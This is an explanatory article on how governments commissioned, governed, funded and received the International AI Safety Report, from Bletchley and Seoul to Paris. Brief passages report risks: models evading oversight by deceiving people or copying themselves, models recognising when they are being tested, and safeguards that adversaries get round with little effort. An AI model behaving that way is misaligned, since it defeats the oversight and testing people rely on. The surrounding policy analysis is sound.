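# The Seoul AI Summit's Endorsement of the International AI Safety Report

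## How governments commissioned the report and set its rules

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on what advanced artificial intelligence can do, what risks it carries and which technical methods reduce those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs the work, and about 30 governments support it. An interim report appeared on 17 May 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union backed the project. Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative did the same on 22 May.

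The leaders at the Seoul summit backed the report in the Seoul Declaration's annex on scientific cooperation, which the UK government published as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In the annex, they affirmed that they meant to use "assessments such as the International AI Safety Report" to guide and align their policies, "where appropriate". Accounts of the summit often say that the leaders "welcomed" the interim report in the Declaration itself, but its nine paragraphs, as published on the UK government's website, welcome the annex and do not mention the report. A government can promise to use an assessment without accepting anything in it, and no government had needed to accept or reject the contents of this one, since the rules left the text to Bengio.

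### The commission at Bletchley Park

The project goes back to the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day the countries present agreed the summit's main text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and pledged to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but did not mention a report.

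The commission came a day later in a separate chair's statement, the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023). It said the countries had agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, roughly the general-purpose models that match or exceed the best of the day. In May 2024, the UK government's press release *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* nonetheless presented the report as part of the Bletchley Declaration.

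The UK commissioned Bengio to chair the report and promised to provide administrative staff, called the Secretariat. The countries at the summit and other partner countries would send representatives to an Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio's team was to summarise the best existing research and identify where more was needed, without producing new material or making policy or regulatory recommendations. The ban on recommendations probably made it easier to get both China and the United States to support the report, since neither had to fear that Bengio's team would propose a regulation it disliked.

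### The principles and procedures

The UK government published the working rules on 1 February 2024 as *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which was then the report's own title. The rules cover the two versions of the first report, which the UK planned for the second and fourth quarters of that year. They give most of the power to the Chair.

Bengio picks the writers, and the Secretariat advises him on the composition of the group and handles recruitment. He also appoints senior advisers, who give the writers direction and support. The writers may use sources that have not been peer-reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for peer review, but they must use only high-quality work and state where experts disagree.

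Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country nominates one member, as do the EU and the UN. The Panel should meet at least twice during the writing of a report, with Bengio in the chair. Its members comment on drafts, and the Secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the edits. This gave members some influence over the interim report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). In his foreword, Bengio credited them with helping to shape its scope at the outset. Yi Zeng, the Chinese member, said he was glad to see his major suggestions in the text, in a comment that the UK government released with the report. But the Panel can only advise, so the UK government overstated its role by crediting it, on the web page for the interim report, with overseeing the work.

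As Chair, Bengio makes the final decisions on the report's scope, the writing group's membership and the content, including its final wording. When Panel members disagree about the content, Bengio and the Secretariat first seek a consensus, and Bengio decides if they can't reach one. The members then receive a near-final version, and any who still object can have their differing views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

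One member used this right in the interim report. Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland was concerned that its general tone was "excessively negative". Seoighe argued that readers might conclude the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that the report would then have less influence on policymakers. Seoighe also asked for future editions to cover regulatory approaches and human rights assessments, and called the lack of the latter a significant omission. The other 31 members, including the American and Chinese nominees, recorded nothing, but this is weak evidence that they agreed because the rules did not require members to register assent.

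Accounts differ on who made these rules. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, that the UK set them unilaterally and gave the Chair full editorial control. In *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), its page for the final report, the UK government described them as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". The UK published the rules the day it announced the Panel, so the members can have had little time to negotiate them as a group, though they may have agreed to them later.

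The UK was also more involved in the daily work than any other country. Its AI Safety Institute, a state body that researches and tests advanced models, hosted the Secretariat. The Secretariat's duties included advising Bengio on making the text suitable for a policy audience. The first report is Crown copyright. Bengio wrote in the foreword that the UK had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists, and Seoighe's notes contain no complaint of interference.

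### Comparison with the UN's climate panel

Officials took inspiration from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, according to the UK government's press release of 1 February 2024, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. However, the two designs differ greatly in how much control they give governments. The IPCC (2024) explains in a fact sheet that its member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it, but accept the full report without line-by-line scrutiny.

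The IPCC's procedure gives governments a sense of ownership, which De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, count among the main reasons for its legitimacy with policymakers. The procedure is also slow, taking five to seven years by Pouget and colleagues' estimate, and delegates can weaken the language with caveats and vague terms. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Bengio's team produced its interim report in six months, and governments could not soften its wording, but none of them has endorsed that wording.

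Governments can approve a text line by line and still distance themselves from its findings. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C of warming, then asked for the meeting record to state that its approval was not an endorsement of all the findings. Later, at the UN climate conference COP24, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed "welcoming" the same report. De Pryck and Hulme write that the four countries were concerned that others could use it to call for stronger action. Diplomats can evidently care a good deal about the word "welcome", which the leaders in Seoul did not apply to the AI report.

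### The interim report

The chair's statement at Bletchley had promised a report before the next summit. The February rules split the work into an interim and a full edition, so the leaders in Seoul had only the interim one. Its 75 contributors included the 32 Panel members, a writing group of 16 led by Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, and 26 senior advisers, among them Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund. Bengio excluded company representatives from the process to avoid conflicts of interest, but invited companies and civil society to submit evidence for the full edition.

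The report covered general-purpose AI, which the writers defined as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. They focused on systems at least as capable as the leading systems of spring 2024, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3. They excluded the risks of narrow AI, such as a system that only screens job applicants, and left autonomous weapons to other forums. They also did not try to assess all of AI's benefits. Pouget and colleagues considered the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks, but they found its scope narrow because it omitted recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already had large effects on societies. They added that many governments care at least as much about the benefits of AI as about its dangers.

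The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* described rapid growth in the resources used to train leading models. Training computation was growing about fourfold a year and training data 2.5-fold, while algorithms became 1.5 to 3 times more efficient annually. If these trends held, some models at the end of 2026 would take 40 to 100 times as much computation to train as the most compute-intensive models of 2023. Developers still knew little about how their models worked internally, and tests on sample inputs often missed hazards.

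The writers sorted the risks into three groups:

- malicious use, such as scams, disinformation, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons;
- malfunctions, such as biased decisions, unreliable products and loss of control;
- systemic risks, such as job losses, market concentration, environmental damage and loss of privacy.

The evidence for these risks was uneven. The writers thought fraud and fake sexual images were relatively well documented. They found no strong evidence that the AI systems of May 2024 posed a biological weapons risk, and no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks, though they thought large-scale future threats were hard to rule out. Developers could train models to resist hostile inputs and monitor them after release, but an adversary could typically get around these safeguards with low to moderate effort. No existing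 technique provided a quantitative guarantee of safety.

Much of the report records disagreement among experts. Some thought a slowdown in progress was by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. The main question was whether more data and computation, with refinements of existing methods, would be enough to make models reliable and factually accurate, or whether that required new breakthroughs. Experts also disagreed about loss of control, the scenario in which society can no longer constrain AI systems even when they are clearly causing harm. They broadly agreed that the AI of the time lacked the necessary capabilities, but disputed how plausible the scenario was for later systems, when it might occur and how hard it would be to prevent. The report attributed many such differences to different expectations about which precautions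 society would take and how well they would work.

The International AI Safety Report did not take a side on loss of control, so a government could back it without taking one. A disclaimer at the front also stated that the report did not represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government.

### Country counts and names

Sources put the number of countries behind the report at 28, 29, 30 or "over 30", largely because they count from different lists. The Bletchley Declaration, in the UK government's edition, originally had 29 entries (28 countries and the EU), and Pouget and colleagues use this figure. The chair's statement of the following day has 30 entries because it adds Mexico. These also include the EU, so the UK government counts the EU as a nation when it writes that "30 nations agreed" to the report at Bletchley.

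The Panel has 30 countries. New Zealand was the only one that had not yet joined the Bletchley Declaration when it nominated a member for the interim report; it joined on 23 October 2024. With the EU and the UN, the Panel then had 32 members. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, Bengio applies the Panel's figures to the summit and writes that 30 countries, the EU and the UN agreed to the report there. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) joined the Panel in time for the final report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), raising the number of nominating bodies to 33. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a combined total of "over 30 countries and international organisations".

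The report has also had four names:

- "State of the Science" Report, from 2 November 2023;
- International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, from 1 February 2024;
- International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, on the interim report of 17 May 2024;
- International AI Safety Report, on the final report of 29 January 2025, with the previous name as a subtitle.

The shortest name was in use long before it appeared on the report's cover. The UK government used it in the headline of its February 2024 press release, and the leaders in Seoul used it in the Statement of Intent, four days after the interim report was published under the longer title.

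## What leaders and ministers signed in Seoul

The leaders met online on 21 May 2024 and agreed on two texts, the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Statement of Intent. Ministers met in Seoul the next day and agreed on the Ministerial Statement. All three texts appear in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

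| Text | Signatories | Words on the report | What the words commit them to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | None; the leaders "welcome" the annex | Nothing concerning the report |
| Statement of Intent | The same eleven parties | They intend to use "assessments such as the International AI Safety Report" | Letting such assessments guide their policies "where appropriate" |
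| Ministerial Statement | Ministers of 27 countries and an EU representative | They "note" the interim report, "look forward to" the final one and "resolve to work together to advance" future reports | Joint work on later reports, without details |

No government promised money or staff for the report in any of these texts, and none accepted a deadline for acting on its findings.

### The leaders' texts

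The Declaration is mostly about how countries should govern AI in general. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity connected goals, asked for national rules that are compatible with one another, and supported the creation of AI safety institutes. They also named more than a dozen other documents, processes and organisations. Among these, they looked forward to the final expert report of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which advised the UN Secretary-General, but they did not mention Bengio's report. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024) has the same nine paragraphs, so the omission is not an error in one government's copy.

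The leaders mentioned the report only in paragraph 2.2 of the annex. They affirmed an intention to "leverage and promote common scientific understandings" through assessments of this kind, in order to "guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". A government could read the report and change no policy without breaking this promise. The report is one example of a suitable assessment, so a government could rely on a different one. Each government also decides when using the findings is appropriate. The leaders added that they would act "in line with our governance frameworks", so nobody promised to change existing national rules.

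The leaders hedged the rest of the annex in much the same way. For example, they wrote that their joint steps "may include" sharing information about the risks of AI models "as appropriate". The qualifications therefore don't show that they distrusted this report in particular.

### The ministers' text

The Ministerial Statement is much longer and is the only one of the three texts to mention the interim report as such, near its end in paragraph W2. The ministers noted the report's publication and its work towards a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, but did not comment on its findings. They looked forward to the final report, which they expected before the AI Action Summit in France, and resolved to work together on "future evidence-based reports on AI risk".

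"Resolve" is a fairly strong verb for this text. In the next paragraph, the ministers only "plan" to work with companies, researchers and civil society on risk thresholds, the levels at which the danger from a model would be severe without safeguards. They aimed to have proposals for the thresholds ready before the French summit, but set no date for a response to the report. They came closest to saying that governments should act on the science when they recognised a general need to turn their "collective understanding" into "proactive measures".

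Elsewhere in the statement, the ministers addressed two risks that Bengio's team had also covered. The ministers recognised that models could pose severe risks if they helped non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if they evaded human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Because the ministers were describing possible future capabilities, they did not contradict the interim report's cautious findings about the systems of the time. They did not cite it on either point, so the statement does not show whether the report influenced them.

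### Noting, welcoming and endorsing

Diplomats choose carefully between "note", "welcome" and "endorse". Noting a document records that it exists, welcoming it expresses a favourable view, and endorsing it formally approves its contents. The distinctions are not always clear, but the UN has defined the weakest verb. The General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"*, adopted as decision 55/488 on 7 September 2001, describes both phrases as "neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval".

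The ministers could have used stronger wording. The UN guide *Drafting Resolutions* lists "Notes", "Notes with approval", "Notes with satisfaction" and "Endorses" as separate verbs. The UN's editorial manual counts taking note of reports among "non-substantive or routine matters", along with elections and the dates of meetings. The Seoul summit was not a UN meeting, so these conventions did not bind it, but the foreign ministries that deal with such texts know them well.

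The meaning of "welcome" is more open to dispute. In the 2018 quarrel over the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C of warming, a US State Department spokesman said that the United States was willing to note the report and thank the scientists, but not to welcome it, "as that would denote endorsement of the report" (Scientific American, *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*). On this reading, welcoming a scientific report is nearly the same as endorsing it. Other governments at the same conference were willing to welcome the report, and they may have considered the word a courtesy.

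The ministers gave no recorded reason for only noting the interim report. They may have done so because they had not written it. In the Declaration, the leaders welcomed texts that governments had adopted themselves, such as the OECD's AI principles and a UN General Assembly resolution on AI. They only noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Bengio's report was also written by outsiders, and the ministers called it "independent" in the same sentence that noted it. If they had approved the findings five days after publication, they would have endorsed conclusions they could not change. The neutral verb is therefore weak evidence that they doubted the science.

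### The origin of the claim that leaders "welcomed" the report

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists only the Declaration, its annex and the Ministerial Statement as outcome documents of the Seoul summit. The list includes no separate statement on the report, like the one the chair issued at Bletchley, that could explain the common summary.

The official accounts of the leaders' session do not contain the claim either. The UK government's press release of 21 May, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, presented the network as the main result of the Statement of Intent and did not mention the report. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, who co-chaired the session with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, did not mention it in his opening speech. He used the word "welcome" for the leading role of the UK and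 the United States in setting up safety institutes (*Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). According to the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, Justin Trudeau "endorsed" the Declaration, but the office's summary of the session does not mention the report, although the report's chair works in Montréal.

British ministers were warmer. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, praised the report in a speech in Seoul on 22 May, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*. The same day, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said that states had "resolved to support future reports on AI risk". The statement that ministers signed used the phrase "work together to advance" such reports, which suggests practical help less strongly. A day later Saqib Bhatti, a junior technology minister, told the House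 of Commons that countries had pledged to boost scientific cooperation "by supporting future reports on AI risk", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a copy of the parliamentary record.

The usual summary probably condenses these texts. The leaders welcomed an annex that names the report, and it is easy to leave out the annex. Donelan's praise and the British talk of "support" would have made the shorter version seem accurate. Other summaries are imprecise in different ways. The Korea Economic Institute of America's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* gives one of the aims as to "work toward a common International AI Safety Report", as if the project had not yet begun.

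### The signatories and China

The Seoul signatories are the members of the G7, including the EU, together with Australia, Singapore and South Korea. All ten countries also signed the Ministerial Statement. Another 17 signed only the latter:

- in Asia and the Pacific, India, Indonesia, New Zealand and the Philippines;
- in the Middle East, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates;
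- in Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda;
- in Europe, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine;
- in Latin America, Chile and Mexico.

These 17 countries resolved to advance future reports but did not sign the promise to use the report in their policies. That promise came almost entirely from rich countries, and no country in Africa or Latin America signed it.

The ministers' list of countries is close to the Bletchley Declaration's. It omits Brazil, China and Ireland and adds Mexico and New Zealand, though Mexico had already agreed to support the report in the chair's statement at Bletchley. All 27 countries on the list, and the three missing ones, had a member on the Expert Advisory Panel. Ireland's nominee had recorded the only dissent in the interim report, but had not opposed the project itself. Neither the British nor the Japanese government explained in its account of the summit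 why the three countries had not signed.

The hosts invited China only to the ministerial meeting, as the UK had done at Bletchley, according to Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson in *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. China therefore had no opportunity to join the leaders' promise in the room. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, says that China "refrained from signing" the Declaration, which suggests that China turned down an offer. That is doubtful if it was not invited to the leaders' session.

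The UK government reported that Chinese officials attended in person on 22 May, along with academics, companies and civil society, and took part in the discussions on AI safety. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, names 19 governments as the main participants in the ministers' sessions. China is the only one of the 19 not on the ministry's list of those that adopted the statement.

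The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024* says that Chinese representatives signed "ministerial and business statements". This is wrong about the Ministerial Statement, since China is absent from the British and Japanese lists and from the statement's preamble. The confusion may come from the company pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed.

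China did not sign the Ministerial Statement, but this is poor evidence of its attitude to the report. China had agreed at Bletchley to support the project, and its Panel member, Yi Zeng, had spoken well of the interim version a few days before the summit. The statement also covers risk thresholds, outside testing of models, copyright and many other topics, any of which China could have objected to.

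### How much the backing was worth

Governments had already agreed at Bletchley to support the first report, and on 17 May, before the summit opened, the UK government described the interim version as "supported by over 30 nations". The first report could therefore have been written without the Seoul texts, which added a stated use for it and a prospect of further editions.

Critics and legislators can hold governments to the stated use of the report. Eleven parties, including the United States and the EU, put in writing that assessments like this one should guide their policies and bring those policies closer together. If a government later ignored the report, critics could quote paragraph 2.2, though the government could reply that using the report had not been appropriate. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a University of Oxford report, counts the scientific report among the summits'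 early achievements and partly credits their regular schedule. The ministers contributed by naming the French summit as the occasion for the final version, which gave Bengio's team a date and a political audience.

Observers at the time paid more attention to other results. Allen and Adamson, writing for CSIS, list the report among the outcomes of Bletchley. For Seoul, they emphasise the growing number of safety institutes and their agreement to cooperate. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, a news article on the Declaration and the annex, does not mention the report. The institutes' network also had a quicker and more visible follow-up. Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described itself as "affirming and building on" the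 Statement of Intent.

The ministers' resolution on future reports probably mattered more to the report's survival than the leaders' promise. The rules of February 2024 did not guarantee a second report. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU accepted that there should be more. But they did not say how often reports would appear, who would pay for them or whether Bengio's team would write them, and a government could keep to the resolution by backing a different report on AI risk.

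## Funding, participation and the final report of January 2025

The texts signed in Seoul did not specify who would pay for the report. The UK paid for it through three published contracts worth £982,820 in total, which cover the first report and the 2026 edition.

### The British contracts

The UK government awarded the contract for the first report to Mila, the AI research institute in Montréal that Bengio founded and then led as scientific director. It agreed on 16 August 2024 to pay Mila £200,000, excluding VAT, and published the award notice the same day. The contract covered both the interim and the final report, although the interim report had been published three months earlier. The notice has no start date, end date or breakdown of the sum, so it is unclear whether the money also paid for work already done. The government held no competition because it believed only Mila could supply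 the services, and Mila submitted the only tender.

The contract for the 2026 edition was worth more than three times as much. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced in April 2025 that it planned to pay Mila £720,000. According to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), Mila would find, employ and pay the specialists who write the text, as well as graphic designers, proofreaders and other production staff. DSIT confirmed the direct award on 19 May 2025 and expected the contract to run from 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026. DSIT hired Acolad UK Limited to translate the edition under a separate £62,820 contract, running from 18 September 2025 to 27 February 2026 (DSIT, 2025).

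The reports cost more than these sums because the contracts leave out the salaries of the British staff in the Secretariat. The Secretariat had eight people from the UK's AI Safety Institute and two from Mila for the final report, and nine from the institute and five from Mila for the 2026 edition. It is unclear from the notices whether Mila paid its own Secretariat staff from the contracts. The notices also do not mention Panel members or senior advisers, so any cost of their time would be additional.

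Neither the contract notices nor the UK government's web page for the final report names another funder. The other Seoul signatories did contribute people. For example, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists Australia's Panel member, Bronwyn Fox, and four Australian groups that contributed to the report.

### Participation after Seoul

Bengio's team grew by about a quarter between the interim and the final report, mostly because he appointed more writers.

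| Role | Interim report, May 2024 | Final report, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | 33 |
| Scientific lead | 1 | 1 |
| Writers, including the lead writer | 16 | 29 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 |
| Total | 76 | 96 |

The Panel's extra member was Jerry Sheehan of the OECD. About half of the 33 members worked for governments or state agencies, and most of the others were academics. Japan's nominee, Hiroaki Kitano, was a Sony executive. He had also been on the Panel for the interim report, from which Bengio had otherwise excluded the private sector.

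The new senior advisers included the economist Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton doctoral student and co-author of a sceptical book on AI hype, joined as a writer. Ali reports in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* that Kapoor led the section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He argued that researchers should measure the marginal risk of such models, meaning the danger they add beyond that of existing technology. In one classroom exercise, students used a language model to gather information on making a biological weapon, but all of it was also on Wikipedia. The final report describes a high-level consensus on using marginal risk. Kapoor also told Ali that it was useful to record where experts disagreed, because those areas often need more research.

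Companies and civil society groups were more involved in the final report than in the interim one. The Secretariat had thanked only five organisations, all British, for comments on the interim report, whereas 19 civil society groups and 14 companies reviewed the final one. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu AI. OpenAI was not among them, although much of the new evidence came from tests of its models. It joined the reviewers for the 2026 edition. Bengio and the writers decided which of the reviewers' comments to use.

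### The number of experts

Ninety-six experts contributed to the final report. Bengio gives this figure in his foreword, and it matches the list of contributors, which includes him. (The interim report's figure of 75 is one lower than its list, probably because it leaves out the Chair.) The abstract of the *International AI Safety Report* and the UK government's web page both give 100, as did Kyle (2025), then the UK's technology secretary, in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee. That figure is probably rounded, since adding the ten named members of the Secretariat would give 106.

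Two announcements make a more serious mistake about who chose the experts. The UK government's press release *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* (2025) says that 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated all 100. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) gives the correct total, 96, but also describes them all as nominees. Only the 33 Panel members were nominated, and Bengio chose the writers and senior advisers. The error makes the report look more like the work of governments than it was.

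### Independence from the funder

DSIT awarded the 2025 contract without competition mainly because of Bengio's position. A British minister had appointed him directly as Chair, and the technology secretary had agreed to extend the appointment by 12 months. DSIT argued that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio and that only contracts through his institute, Mila, could ensure this. It added that Mila had the expertise to recruit the right specialists and more academic deep learning researchers than any other institution.

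The accountability argument is not very convincing, because another university could presumably have employed the writers on terms that made them answer to Bengio. Mila's experience with the first report is a better reason, but it makes Mila the most convenient supplier, not necessarily the only possible one. The arrangement also gave Bengio a possible conflict of interest, since he chose the writers and led the institute that received the money. DSIT recorded that it had assessed conflicts of interest but did not publish the assessment in the notice.

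The contract may have made the writers more independent of the British government. They worked for Mila and answered to Bengio, not to British civil servants, and Bengio had the final say on scope and wording. But DSIT still had several ways to influence the work. Its minister decided whether Bengio stayed on as Chair, and its AI Safety Institute provided most of the Secretariat, which advised him regularly. DSIT's chief scientific adviser, Chris Johnson, also replaced the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Angela McLean, as the UK's Panel member for the final report. The Crown owns the text, though this matters less because the licence lets anyone republish it.

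The Panel's review was a partial check on this influence. Nominees from 30 countries, including China and the United States, could comment on drafts and would probably have noticed a text that favoured British interests, but they might not have known what the Secretariat told Bengio in private. Unlike the interim report, the final one has no section for differing views.

Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member, told Silicon Republic (*‘The stakes are high’*, 2025) that during the review Ireland had objected to the treatment of human rights in earlier drafts, and that "the team in the UK" had addressed this in later versions. This suggests that a government nominee's comments changed the text. The UK government's claim that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" is therefore too strong, although Bengio was free to reject such comments.

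There is no sign that DSIT used its position to change the findings. The writers even noted that international competition may lead governments to invest less in managing risks, which is awkward for any government. The UK's money probably gives it more power over whether the report continues than over what the writers conclude. The funding can still affect how people see the report. Ali's article for Princeton, where several contributors worked, calls it a "U.K. government report".

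### The content of the final report

The final report appeared on 29 January 2025, about a month after the date planned in the rules. It draws on evidence published before 5 December 2024 and is organised around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and which techniques can reduce them.

The final report found that the leading models of the time had reached expert level in some tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Companies were investing heavily in AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight, but most agents were not yet reliable enough for widespread use. Experts still disagreed about whether progress would be slow or extremely rapid. If recent trends continued, some models at the end of 2026 would take about 100 times as much computation to train as the largest of 2023, rising to 10,000 times by 2030. The interim report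 had given no figure for 2030.

The International AI Safety Report kept the interim report's three classes of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. One systemic risk was that many hospitals and banks might rely on the same few AI systems, so a single fault could disrupt them all at once.

In all three classes, some harms were already well established, such as scams, fake sexual images, biased outputs and privacy violations. Others were still uncertain, such as large-scale job losses, AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. Experts disagreed about whether these uncertain risks were decades away or could cause harm across society within a few years.

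The International AI Safety Report described some progress on safety techniques but no method that could reliably prevent even plainly unsafe outputs. Tests still often missed hazards because test conditions differed from real use. Outside evaluators usually needed more time, information and access to the models than companies gave them.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

The International AI Safety Report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the main problem that governments face. AI can advance in sudden leaps, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If it waits for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk at all. The report gives the example of students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

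Companies and governments were developing two kinds of rules that might make the dilemma less severe. Under the first, new evidence of a risk triggers measures that a company or regulator has chosen in advance. The second requires developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. The International AI Safety Report recommended neither and left politicians to decide how much caution an uncertain risk deserves.

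The report was partly out of date before it appeared. After the writers had finished, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, which Bengio discussed in a note at the front. The model did much better than any earlier one on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On one test of abstract reasoning, it achieved a result that Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach.

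Bengio took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. The results suggested that developers could overcome some limitations through inference scaling, which lets a model use more computation while it works on a problem. This makes models more expensive to use, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown with its R1 model that researchers could reduce the cost. Bengio cautioned that there was no public information yet about how o3 performed in the real world. The writers left the text of their chapters unchanged and added footnotes referring readers to the note.

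### Changes from the interim report

The final International AI Safety Report added a section on open-weight models and paid more attention to gaps in the evidence and the choices facing policymakers. It also warned that uncertainty about AI can lead to fatalism and stressed that people's decisions will determine AI's future. This may have been a response to Seoighe's complaint about the interim report's negative tone, though that report had also stated that nothing about AI's future was inevitable.

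The interim report of May 2024 found no strong evidence that the models of the time posed a biological weapons risk. The final report of January 2025 cited tests of OpenAI's o1 in which evaluators preferred the model's plans for producing biological weapons to plans by experts with a PhD 72% of the time. OpenAI raised its own rating of the model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". The final report added that even with a good plan, making a weapon still takes expertise, materials and skilled laboratory work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

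The International AI Safety Report described only modest advances in abilities relevant to loss of control, such as using computers autonomously and finding ways to evade oversight. It still reported broad agreement that the AI of the time could not cause a loss of control.

### One finding in both versions: cyberattacks

The writers updated their conclusions on cyberattacks. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* had found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. Models could complete basic exercises and break into a highly insecure website, but failed at attacks that required planning over many steps.

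Eight months later, in the *International AI Safety Report*, the writers concluded that attackers were beginning to use general-purpose AI and that the risks were growing but still limited. They based this on several new results:

- On material from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, OpenAI's o1 found 79% of the vulnerabilities in software without human help. GPT-4o, released four months earlier, found 21%.
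- On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the best score rose from 10% for a model released in March 2024 to 17.5% for one released that June.
- Google's Big Sleep system helped to discover an unknown vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database program, and developers fixed it.
- Hacking groups with state support reportedly used AI to translate technical papers, study known vulnerabilities and correct errors in their code.

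The International AI Safety Report also described limits to models' hacking abilities. Without guidance, models could not solve exercises that took the best human teams more than 11 minutes. No published system had yet broken into a real network on its own. The test scores could be too high because the models' training data included similar code, or too low because they excluded near misses that a human attacker could easily complete.

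The interim report of May 2024 found no substantial evidence that AI had abilities that could shift the balance in favour of cyber attackers. The final report of January 2025 called AI's effect on the balance between attackers and defenders unclear. It said attackers would be likely to gain if AI automated tasks needed for attacks but not the matching defences, or if attackers had access to better AI than some defenders. Hospitals, for example, have small security budgets and old, complicated networks, and may be slow to adopt AI defences.

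The new conclusion was stronger than the earlier one but did not contradict it. The interim report had said in May 2024 that evidence was lacking, not that AI would remain unable to carry out such attacks. A government reassured by the interim finding would have had to reconsider within a year.

The final report's account of AI's abilities soon became outdated. By February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. AI companies had found more evidence that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. Testing had become harder because models more often recognised when they were being evaluated. Later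 models have exceeded the programming figures in the 2026 edition.

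## How the Seoul signatories received the report, from Paris to the 2026 edition

Bengio's team published the final report on 29 January 2025, in time for the AI Action Summit in Paris, as the ministers in Seoul had hoped. The summit opened on 10 February, and the next day the participants issued the Paris statement, which did not mention the report.

### The Paris statement

The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories of the Paris statement. They include nine of the eleven Seoul signatories, and China, which had signed none of the Seoul texts. The other two Seoul signatories, the United States and the United Kingdom, did not sign.

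The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing international cooperation on AI safety and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". This probably refers to the pledges by AI companies and not to the report, which contains no commitments.

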